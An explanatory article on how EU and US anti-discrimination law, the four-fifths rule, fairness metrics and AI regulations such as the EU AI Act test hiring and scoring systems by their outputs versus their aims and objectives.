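# Non-discrimination rules for AI: testing a system's outputs instead of its objective

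## What do discrimination laws test: reasons, effects or aims?

Non-discrimination rules for artificial intelligence are laws, standards and published principles that forbid automated systems from putting people at a disadvantage because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. They apply to software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or selects patients for extra care. Most borrow their vocabulary from laws written decades earlier for employers, landlords and public officials.

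Regulators and developers mostly check compliance with non-discrimination rules using an outcome test, meaning any test computed from a system's decisions or their effects. A common one is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a hiring tool passes 30 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men, the ratio is 0.6. An auditor can calculate it from only the decisions and each applicant's group. The calculation doesn't include what the developers trained the system to predict or what the trained system in fact pursues, so a system with a wrong objective can still produce acceptable figures. How much that matters depends partly on what courts looked for in discrimination cases before there was software to test. Courts in Europe and the United States looked for more than a gap in results.

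### The definitions

European Union law is worded more compactly. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in employment, education, health care, housing and the supply of goods and services. Other directives use similar terms for sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and British law uses the same two concepts, direct and indirect discrimination.

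Under Article 2 of the Directive, direct discrimination occurs where someone treats one person less favourably than another "in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin". The other person can be hypothetical, so it is enough that someone of a different origin would have been treated better. Indirect discrimination occurs where "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of some racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary". According to the European Commission (2006), the drafters based the definition of direct discrimination on earlier sex discrimination legislation and the definition of indirect discrimination on the case law of the European Court of Justice.

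Neither definition mentions a motive. An employer who turns away Roma applicants because he expects his customers to complain may not dislike Roma people himself, but he has still treated them worse on grounds of ethnic origin. *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78* (Tobler, 2022) describes indirect discrimination as a concept based on effects, for which the intent of whoever made the rule is irrelevant.

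In the United States, the main statute on employment discrimination is *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, enforced by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. It forbids an employer to refuse to hire, dismiss or otherwise discriminate against anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. American lawyers call such a breach disparate treatment, which the U.S. Supreme Court equated with intentional discrimination in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The other branch, disparate impact, covers policies that are not intended to discriminate but in fact disproportionately harm a protected group. The two branches separated gradually. *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022), a law review article, argues that the Supreme Court split one broad prohibition into two theories in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), and so lost sight of economic parity for Black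 workers.

The European and American pairs are similar but not equivalent, though much writing on AI treats them as translations of each other. Disparate treatment requires intent, and a claimant must show that the characteristic was at least "a motivating factor" in the decision. Direct discrimination depends on the ground of the decision, whatever the decision-maker had in mind. An employer who rejects women because they are women commits both, so the difference is hard to see in ordinary cases.

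The EU's Court of Justice can class the use of a criterion as direct discrimination if the criterion is inseparable from a protected characteristic, even if it formally concerns something else, as Tobler explains. *Law: Fairness and Discrimination*, a teaching text for computer scientists adapted from a 2023 paper by Hilde Weerts and colleagues, applies this idea to a CV-ranking tool that Amazon was developing in 2017 and says it never used. The tool marked applicants down for words that revealed their sex, such as a mention of a women's chess team. If Amazon had deployed it in the EU and a court had found those words "inextricably linked" with sex, the tool would have discriminated directly, whatever its developers intended. In an American court, a claimant relying on disparate treatment would have had to prove intent to discriminate.

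### Effects under the statute, purpose under the Constitution

American disparate impact law begins with the Supreme Court's judgment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), reprinted by FindLaw (2024). Duke Power had 95 employees at its steam station in Draper, North Carolina, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it kept its Black workers in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. No Black employee moved to one of those departments until August 1966, five months after workers filed charges with the EEOC. The first to move was a high school graduate who had worked at the company since 1953.

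The company had required a high school diploma in its better departments since 1955. When it dropped the racial bar, it extended the diploma requirement to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees, with pass marks near the national median for high school graduates. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two.

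Although the timing looks bad, the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court left that finding alone and noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish school. It still ruled for the workers. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

The opinion in *Griggs* is narrower than that sentence, which is often used to sum up the case and makes it sound like a ban on unequal results. The Court rejected the diploma and test requirements because they both produced a disparity and had no demonstrated link to the work. Duke Power had adopted them without meaningful study, on the general belief, as a vice president testified, that they would improve the workforce. White employees without diplomas, hired before the diploma rule, had done their jobs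 well and won promotions. Burger added that Congress had not ordered employers to prefer the less qualified, and that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". On that reasoning, an employer might have kept its tests despite the disparity if it could show that they identified people able to do the job.

Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend this approach to constitutional law. Two rejected applicants to the Washington, D.C., police force challenged Test 21, a federal civil-service exam in vocabulary, reading and comprehension on which recruits had to score 40 out of 80. Black candidates failed it about four times as often as white candidates. The Court of Appeals applied *Griggs* and ruled for the applicants. The Supreme Court reversed because the claim rested on the Constitution's guarantee of equal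 protection, not on Title VII. An official act violates that guarantee only if it has a discriminatory purpose, so an unequal effect is not enough on its own.

Justice White's majority opinion gives a practical reason. If unequal effect were enough, courts would have to demand a compelling justification for many tax, welfare and licensing laws that weigh more heavily on the poor, and therefore on the average Black citizen. The opinion still allows judges to infer a discriminatory purpose from all the circumstances, including unequal effect, and accepts that the effect is sometimes so extreme that no innocent explanation is left, as when a county's juries never include a Black member. In Washington v. Davis, the circumstances suggested no such purpose, because the department had actively recruited Black officers, who had made up 44% of new recruits since 1969. The Court also thought that Test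 21 met standards like those of Title VII, since scores on it were related to performance in the police training course.

So within one country, a gap in pass rates can require an employer to justify its test under a statute, even though the same gap would not by itself prove discrimination under the Constitution. Judges and scholars also disagree on whether disparate impact is a wrong in itself or only a way of catching intent that a claimant cannot prove.

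### From a disparity to a verdict

A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps. The claimant must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the claimant may treat the whole process as one practice. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that serves the same need but disadvantages the group less. Under the statute, business necessity is not a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

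European law follows a similar sequence. Once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the respondent, who must justify the measure. The court looks for a legitimate aim and then tests whether the means are proportionate to it. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable for achieving the aim, which requires the respondent to pursue that aim consistently and systematically. It is necessary if no measure with a milder effect on the group would achieve the aim. According to Tobler, the Court of Justice readily accepts most aims, and respondents have difficulty showing proportionality.

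European and American law differ in two ways that matter in practice. In Europe, whether a milder alternative exists is part of the necessity test, so the respondent bears the burden of proof, whereas in the United States the claimant has to produce the alternative. Statistics also have a smaller role in Europe. The Directive's preamble mentions them as one permissible kind of evidence, and *Law: Fairness and Discrimination* says that EU statutes contain no fairness metric with a threshold.

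Minimum heights for jobs show how the steps work, because both U.S. and EU courts have ruled on them. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Alabama law that required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Dianne Rawlinson, a 22-year-old graduate who had studied correctional psychology, was too light. In *Kalliri* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Greek rule that required both men and women to be at least 1.70 metres tall to enter the police school. Maria-Eleni Kalliri was 1.68 metres tall.

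Neither case established discrimination in the reason for the decision. The Greek law treated male and female applicants identically, so the Court of Justice ruled out direct discrimination. Rawlinson did not claim that the height and weight minimums were intended to keep women out.

Alabama's height minimum alone would exclude 33.29% of American women aged 18 to 79 and 1.28% of men. That means 66.71% of women and 98.72% of men pass, an impact ratio of about 0.68. This is below the 0.8 threshold that American enforcement agencies adopted a year later as a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. The height and weight minimums together would exclude 41.13% of women and, by the trial court's figures, under 1% of men. Alabama objected that these were national figures and that Rawlinson had produced none on actual applicants. The Supreme Court rejected this objection because a woman who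 knows she is too short can see that applying is futile, so she never appears in the applicant data. An impact ratio computed from applications alone has the same problem. The Court of Justice used no percentages and relied on the Greek court's finding that far more women than men are shorter than 1.70 metres.

So far both rules look unlawful, and a test of outputs would end here. But the rules may still be lawful if the state has a good reason for them. Greece said its aim was a police force able to do its work, and the Court of Justice accepted that aim as legitimate. Alabama said that guards need physical strength, and the Supreme Court was willing to assume that they do.

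Both rules failed because neither was shown to be a suitable means to its aim. Alabama had offered no evidence that height and weight correlate with the strength a guard needs. The Court of Justice observed that some police work, such as traffic control, does not require great force, and that shorter people do not naturally lack the aptitude for work that does. Greece's own practice also weakened its case. The police school had admitted women from 1.65 metres until 2003, and the armed forces, port police and coast guard accepted women from 1.60 metres.

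Both courts pointed to the same alternative: an employer who wants strong recruits can test their strength. The Supreme Court said that a properly validated strength test would satisfy Title VII, and the Court of Justice suggested that Greece select candidates by specific tests of physical ability. The Court of Justice left the final assessment to the Greek court but made clear that it saw no justification for Greece's rule.

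Justice Rehnquist agreed with the result in *Dothard* but wrote separately that a different argument could easily have changed it. Alabama had argued only that guards must be strong. It might have argued that they must *look* strong, since tall and heavy guards may have a psychological effect on prisoners. Rehnquist thought the state could have kept its height and weight minimums if it had made that argument at trial, because a strength test would not have been an adequate substitute. Chief Justice Burger and Justice Blackmun joined his opinion, though one can doubt that the argument deserves to succeed. The example is still useful because the verdict changes with the state's aim while the rule, the applicants and the percentages stay the same, so statistics on who met the height minimum could not distinguish the two cases.

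This is limited evidence about aims, because the aim that counted in Alabama was the one the state's lawyers pleaded. Rehnquist held the state to the argument it had made at trial, and nobody had to establish what the legislators who wrote the height rule had wanted. When courts examine aims, they examine a stated purpose and how well the rule fits it.

### Four things that "objective" can mean

People who discuss AI and discrimination use the word "objective" in at least four senses, and their arguments go wrong when they switch between them.

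A decision-maker's motive is different from a rule's aim. Courts look for motive under *Washington v. Davis* and in disparate treatment claims. They examine a rule's aim, meaning what it is supposed to achieve, at the justification stage (the part of the case on business necessity or legitimate aim). The two can differ even for a single rule. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the city of Jackson, Mississippi, had closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate its facilities. The ordinance had legitimate aims, to keep the peace and to avoid running the pools at a loss, but the challengers said the councilmen had acted from racial motives. The Supreme Court refused to strike down the ordinance on evidence of those motives. Justice White later read that refusal narrowly in *Washington v. Davis*.

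Machine learning adds two more. Suppose that a police school drops its height rule and instead ranks candidates with a model trained on the records of past recruits. Someone chooses to have the model predict the rating that supervisors gave each recruit after a year. That rating is the training target, the quantity that developers specify for a system to predict or maximise. The target differs from the school's aim, which is still a police force able to do its work. If supervisors have tended to rate tall officers generously, the target has the old height rule partly built into it. *Law: Fairness and Discrimination* makes the same point about Amazon's tool, where past hiring decisions may have been a poor measure of how good an employee was.

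The learned objective is what the trained system in fact pursues. Suppose that nearly all the highly rated recruits in the past had belonged to a sports club, and that the model has come to rank candidates by signs of club membership. On the old records this works about as well as predicting the rating, so the model's accuracy doesn't reveal the difference. The model will wrongly give a low rank to a candidate who never joined a club but would earn an excellent rating. Nobody chose this objective, and no document records it. A court can question the person who had a motive, an aim appears in pleadings, and an auditor can look up a training target in the code, but a learned objective has to be inferred from the system's behaviour or internal workings.

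In EU law, a rule is "objectively justified" if its justification is supported by evidence that a court can assess, and not merely by the opinion of whoever made the rule. "Objectively" here does not refer to anything that a system optimises. The two senses are easy to confuse because European texts also use the noun "objective" for an aim. The question that the Greek court referred in *Kalliri*, for example, contains both "objectively justified" and, a few words later, "the objective pursued by the measure". A finding that a hiring model is objectively justified would mean that its use serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means, not that anyone had established the model's learned objective.

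## How did a legal rule of thumb become a number computed from outputs?

Neither *Griggs* nor *Dothard* settled how large a gap in pass rates must be before an employer has to justify its test. Federal agencies needed a working answer to decide which employers to investigate, but at first they could not agree on one. According to an introduction to the rules reproduced by the Office of Justice Programs, by the end of 1976 the EEOC had one set of guidelines, while the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission had another. In August 1978 the four agencies jointly issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which contain the four-fifths rule.

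### A threshold for investigators

Under the Guidelines, as they appear in the EEOC's regulations (2024), the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The impact ratio is the group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, and the agencies compare it with 0.8.

Suppose an employer selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, which is below 0.8. A smaller employer selects 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, and its ratio of 0.67 looks slightly worse. But if it had picked one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would still be 0.67, this time to the disadvantage of men. Raghavan and Kim (2024) use the same small-firm example in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* to explain that the ratio measures the size of a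 gap, not how likely such a gap is to arise by chance. Even the larger employer's figures are weak evidence that its procedure favours men. By a standard significance test, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in seven if the procedure favoured neither sex. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, such a gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The drafters allowed a ratio above 0.8 to count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of minority or female candidates.

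A low ratio mattered to employers because an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must validate it, which means showing by methods that industrial psychologists accept that the procedure measures or predicts job performance. The employer should also look for equally valid procedures with less adverse impact as part of the study. The agencies do not ask for validation when there is no adverse impact. If the hiring process as a whole has none, they usually do not examine its separate parts, a policy known in the Guidelines as the "bottom line". From the start, an acceptable ratio meant that nobody had to find out what a test measured. This was a reasonable way to ration investigators' time, but it also gave employers a strong reason to aim for the ratio, because validation was technical and expensive.

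Courts never adopted the rule as their own test. The Supreme Court described it in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) as no more than a rule of thumb, and appeals courts give more weight to significance tests. Raghavan and Kim summarize the case law as showing that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. When the EEOC applied the Guidelines to hiring algorithms in 2023, it also warned that a tool could comply with the four-fifths rule and still be unlawful, as Mondaq reported in *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*.

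The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion calling them unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office, OPM (2026), then removed references to them from its own regulations. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent a final rule to the White House for review that would rescind the interpretive parts of its version. Those parts probably include the guidance on adverse impact, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Employers could still face disparate impact claims, because Title VII itself creates that liability.

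### From evidence to definition

The ratio no longer depends on the agencies that introduced it, because computer scientists have made it a measure of their own. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the rule into a definition for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes such as "hire" and "reject". Under their definition, a data set has disparate impact if

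P(selected | minority group) ÷ P(selected | majority group) ≤ 0.8

where P(selected | minority group) is the share of the minority group that the employer selects. In 1978 a low ratio was evidence that an agency might act on. Here it is what "disparate impact" means.

The paper acknowledges that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, that business necessity can excuse it, and that the Supreme Court has resisted a rigid formula. It also acknowledges in a footnote that its definition leaves out statistical significance and people outside the data.

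Feldman and colleagues wanted a way to check for disparate impact without inspecting the algorithm. In their example, Bob has to check a hiring program used by an employer, Alice, but cannot see how it works. He tries to predict each applicant's group from their other attributes, such as test scores. If he cannot, no program that uses only those attributes can select the groups at very different rates. He measures his success by the balanced error rate, the average of his error rates on the two groups, which is 0.5 if he guesses at random.

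The employer with 100 applicants of each sex shows how this connects to the four-fifths rule. Suppose Bob can reproduce its decisions from the applicants' attributes, and guesses that everyone selected is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. He is wrong about 70% of the men and 21% of the women, so his balanced error rate is 0.455. Feldman and colleagues proved that the 0.8 threshold corresponds to a balanced error rate of 1/2 − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the minority group. Here β is 0.21, so the corresponding error rate is about 0.474. Bob's error rate is lower, which means he can predict sex too well, so the data set fails.

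In one respect, a pass on this test is broader than an acceptable impact ratio for a single program. It covers any classifier built on the same attributes, whatever the classifier predicts and whatever Alice intends. But it applies only to the given data set and only to the size of the gap. A program could pass and still select people based on something unrelated to the job.

Feldman and colleagues say they follow legal precedent by certifying outcomes and "making no judgment on the algorithm itself". This is a selective reading of *Griggs*, since the Supreme Court did judge whether Duke Power's requirements were related to the work.

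Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that one part of the legal doctrine has come to stand for all of it. Lawyers use "disparate impact" for a body of law and for a finding that someone has broken it, and computer scientists now also use it for a ratio. Watkins and colleagues trace how the 1978 wording became the computer scientists' definition. The definition omits the enforcement agencies and replaces "will generally be regarded as evidence of" with "defines". It also extends the rule from employment decisions to any decision with a good and a bad outcome, and from race, sex and ethnic group to any characteristic with two values.

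They also point out that the definition compares each group with the majority, whereas the Guidelines use the group with the highest selection rate. This can change the result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of Asian applicants, 42% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants, and most applicants are white. For Black applicants, the ratio under the Guidelines is 36 ÷ 50 = 0.72, a sign of adverse impact. Compared with the white majority, the ratio is 36 ÷ 42, or about 0.86, which passes.

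Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call the ratio irrelevant to a finding of disparate impact. Raghavan and Kim cite cases in which a ratio below 0.8 was enough to make an employer defend its practice. But the objection to the definition itself holds, and it matters in practice because popular fairness software reports the ratio under the name "disparate impact", which developers can easily mistake for a legal conclusion.

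### Metrics that cannot all be satisfied

The impact ratio does not depend on whether a system's decisions were correct. Researchers therefore proposed other metrics, most of which use three quantities: a person's group (A), the system's prediction (Ŷ, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no), and the outcome the system is trained to predict (Y), such as whether an applicant would still be in the job after two years.

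Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

This is an impact ratio of exactly 1, so the four-fifths rule is a looser version of it.

Equalized odds requires the same rate of positive predictions among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

This metric requires that applicants who would stay have the same chance of a recommendation whatever their group, and that the same be true of applicants who would leave. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) and proved there that metrics of this kind cannot distinguish some systems that base their outputs on different grounds.

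Calibration applies to systems that give each person a score S, and requires a score to mean the same thing in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

If 70% of the men with a certain score would stay in the job, then 70% of the women with that score would stay too.

Equalized odds and calibration generally conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with Y = 1. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women would stay for two years. A tool recommends 80% of those who would stay and 20% of those who would leave, in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. It recommends 40 + 10 = 50 men, of whom 80% would stay, and 16 + 16 = 32 women, of whom only 50% would stay. The tool is therefore not calibrated, because a recommended man is much more likely to stay than a recommended woman. It also fails the four-fifths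 rule, because women are recommended at only 0.64 times the rate of men (32% ÷ 50%).

To make a recommendation equally reliable for women, the developer could keep the 16 correct recommendations and cut the mistaken ones from 16 to 4. Then 80% of the recommended women would stay. But the tool would recommend only 5% of the women who would leave, compared with 20% of the men who would leave, so it would no longer satisfy equalized odds. The impact ratio would also fall to 0.40.

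Better engineering would not remove the conflict unless it made the predictions perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct, TPR is the share of actual positives that the system finds, and FPR is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly marks as positive. If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR must also differ, unless the system makes no false positive errors or finds no actual positives. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017).

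These results explained a public dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica checked the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a given rating implied a similar likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

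Both sides calculated correctly. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data had reoffended, so a score that was about equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal errors unless it missed many more reoffenders in one group. Which inequality matters more is a moral and legal question. Both sides also used police and jail records to determine who had reoffended. If the police arrested Black people more readily for the same conduct, then Y was biased, and neither side's figures would have revealed it.

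The choice is harder under European law. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed the case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) and concluded that the courts' reasoning depends too much on context to fit any fixed metric. Judges decide case by case whom to compare, what counts as a disadvantage, how large it must be and what evidence will prove it. The Court of Justice used no percentages in *Kalliri*, which fits this account. The three scholars propose a statistic of their own, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejected candidates with its share of the accepted ones, within categories such as the type of job. They offer it to judges as a common starting point for evidence and leave the verdict to them. This seems right, but it means developers cannot know before a case whether their system is lawful.

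### Testing a practice and building to a test

Raghavan and Kim worry less about the arithmetic than about a change in how people use it. Courts apply parity tests (Raghavan and Kim's term for any comparison of selection rates) to decisions an employer has already made about real applicants. The result is one piece of evidence on whether the employer's practice caused a disparity. A developer who uses the same test while building a model turns it into a target, changing the instruction to the computer from "find the most accurate model" to "find the most accurate model with an impact ratio of at least 0.8".

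Companies that sell hiring tools often do this by hand. They build a model, compare selection rates, remove the data attributes that contribute to any large difference, and rebuild it until it passes. This may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination, but it also makes it hard for a rejected applicant to bring a case, because the company has already removed the difference in selection rates that would have opened one.

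Meeting a target of this kind is very weak evidence that a model is any good. A tool that picks applicants at random will on average pass any parity test, though its choices have nothing to do with who can do the job. Developers also have a lot of freedom in how they run the test. A firm can add well-qualified women to its test data, or use a data set too small for any difference to be statistically significant. If the tool produces scores, the firm can choose a cut-off at which the selection rates match, even if one group ranks well below the other. An employer who interviews from the top of the list down will then see mostly the favoured group.

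Still, developers, who have past data with known outcomes, can check some things that a court cannot. Once a tool is in use, nobody can calculate equalized odds or calibration for all applicants, since an employer never learns whether the people it rejected would have stayed for two years. Raghavan and Kim would therefore keep parity tests in audits before deployment. They would also have firms report the model's accuracy overall and for each group, and whether its scores mean the same thing across groups. They would not let a firm use a passed audit as a defence in later legal cases, because that would reward firms for manipulating the audit.

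### The case for a crude number

The four-fifths rule has persisted despite many objections, partly because anyone can calculate the ratio. Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, credit the rule with "intuitive appeal" and "arithmetic directness", but also find many ambiguities in it. A regulator can easily ask thousands of employers for the same ratio. Outsiders can check the ratio without access to the program, and Feldman and colleagues saw an advantage in letting companies keep their algorithms secret.

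However, the ratio can mislead when it is used to compare employers. Raghavan and Kim give the example of a selective employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants. Its ratio is 0.75, so it fails the four-fifths rule. Another employer hires 90% of white and 73% of Black applicants and passes with a ratio of 0.81. Yet for every 1,000 Black applicants, the second employer hires 170 fewer than it would at its white hiring rate, while the first hires only 5 fewer.

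Outside checks also depend on records of applicants' race and sex. A separate EEOC proposal would rescind the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements. According to the National Law Review, that proposal and a plan to end the workforce reports that employers file with the agency could together remove the main federal duty to collect such data.

The best argument for the ratio is that it leaves out Y, the outcome the model is trained to predict. Suppose a company's managers hired 30% of men and 15% of equally able women in the past, and a developer trains a model to predict their decisions. A model that reproduces those decisions perfectly satisfies equalized odds and is perfectly calibrated, because both metrics treat the decisions as the truth and so find no errors. Only the impact ratio, at 0.5, would raise suspicion. Raghavan and Kim note this advantage of parity tests over measures that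 rely on possibly biased records. The cruder test can therefore expose a bad training target that more sophisticated tests miss, provided that the target produces a gap between the groups in the data tested.

A poor parity ratio can also give a firm a reason to look for a less discriminatory model, since models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in their selection rates. In a 2023 document, the EEOC warned that a firm may be liable if it finds a less discriminatory algorithm during development and does not adopt it.

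### The legal steps that the ratio leaves out

A court or agency that knows only the impact ratio still has to settle several questions before it can find discrimination:

- Whom should it compare? Watkins and colleagues give the example of firefighters in Brooklyn, whom one could compare with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The ratio starts from whichever pool someone has already chosen.
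- Could the gap be an accident? The ratio is the same for 10 applicants as for 10,000.
- Which practice caused it? A ratio for the whole hiring process can hide a test that screens out one group and a later stage that makes up the numbers.
- Is there a good enough reason for the practice? Nothing in the selection rates indicates whether a test relates to the job or whether a legitimate aim justifies it.
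- Was there a less discriminatory alternative? Answering this takes at least one other practice or model, and evidence of how well each serves the employer's need.
- On what ground did the employer reject this particular person? An employer who turns a woman away because she is a woman has discriminated against her even if it selects men and women at the same rate.

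## In what form did non-discrimination enter AI principles and AI laws?

Courts settle questions like these one case at a time, usually long after the disputed decision. From 2019, international bodies and then legislatures tried to write rules that AI developers could follow in advance. Nearly all of them included non-discrimination, but they differed on whether to examine a system's outputs, its data, the way an organisation managed it, or its purpose.

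### Principles without a threshold

One of the first sets of AI principles was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The fifth of its seven requirements is "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". The experts advised developers to remove discriminatory bias from data while collecting it, where possible. Because bias can also come from how people program a system, they recommended oversight processes to examine the system's purpose, constraints, requirements and decisions. They also wanted developers to make systems accessible to disabled people, consult those affected and hire staff from varied backgrounds. Most of these recommendations have little to do with statistics on a system's outputs, and one explicitly covers its purpose.

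The group also wrote a list of questions for developers, which it revised as the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2020). Developers should say how they avoid bias in the data and in the algorithm's design, and whether the data represent the people the system will be used on. They should also say which definition of fairness they chose, whether they considered others, and whether they have a quantitative analysis or metrics to test it. This last question moves the broad principle toward measurement, but the experts named no metric and set no pass mark. One company could choose demographic parity and another equalized odds, and a tool that satisfies one can fail the other.

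The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and revised it in 2024. It lists non-discrimination and equality among other values such as dignity, privacy and labour rights. Under the Recommendation, developers and users of AI should respect these values and put safeguards in place, such as human oversight, but the principle includes no test of whether they have done so.

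The OECD's definition of an AI system is more relevant to objectives than its fairness principle. Since 2023 the definition has described a machine-based system that works out how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union used nearly the same words in its AI Act, and a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. So the drafters knew about something close to the gap between an aim and a learned objective. They used this distinction to decide which software the Act covers but did not mention it in the article on bias.

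UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Under fairness, they called for all reasonable efforts to avoid "discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes", and for an effective remedy for people who suffer discrimination. Under a separate heading, proportionality, they said that an AI method should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, which is close to the justification stage in European discrimination law. This refers to the aim of the people who chose the method, so a system that had learned to pursue a different aim could still appear to comply.

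In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. An organisation that follows it first records what the system is for and who will use it, then measures the risks and decides how to manage them. NIST distinguishes three sources of bias, all of which can occur without any intent to discriminate: institutions and society at large, data and computation, and human thinking. It also warns that a system whose predictions are roughly balanced between groups may still be unfair, for instance because disabled people cannot use it. Someone who worked only from the companion *Playbook* could easily miss this warning. The *Playbook* suggests how to carry out each step and lists demographic parity and equalized odds among the metrics to consider.

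### What the EU's AI Act requires providers to examine

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its strictest general duties are for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. General-purpose models have separate duties and a voluntary code of practice. The Act's main provision on bias, Article 10, concerns data.

*Article 10*, which the European Commission reproduces online, requires providers to examine their data for possible biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate any biases they identify. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. Article 10 contains no selection rate, error rate or threshold.

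Two less prominent requirements in Article 10 relate more closely to the training target. Under the amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, providers must manage how they prepare data, including how they label it, and set out their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". If Article 10 applied to the police school's model, which is trained on supervisors' ratings of past recruits, the provider would have to write down the assumption that a good rating represents good police work. An inspector could then ask whether supervisors favour tall officers. A written assumption makes a wrong target easier to question than an impact ratio does, but only if the provider states it honestly and somebody challenges it.

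Providers must also keep the technical documentation described in Annex IV of the Act. It must state what the system is "designed to optimise for", meaning its training target, and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. So the Act does involve outputs, but providers must record them alongside the data and the design. A record of what a system is designed to optimise for can be accurate even if the trained system optimises for something else.

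To look for bias by ethnic origin, a provider usually needs to know people's ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive, along with religion, health and sexual orientation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the AI Act's permission to process such data into a new Article 4a and extended it. Providers of high-risk systems already had this permission. Companies that use those systems now have it too, as do providers and users of other AI systems. They may process sensitive data only if no other data, including synthetic data, would do, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. They also may not let other parties access the data, which seems to rule out simply handing it to an outside auditor. The article does not require those newly covered to look for bias.

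### A standard that is still a draft

Article 10 doesn't specify how much bias is too much or how to measure it. The EU usually leaves such details to a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to comply. A standard on bias could therefore determine whether Article 10 works as an outcome test.

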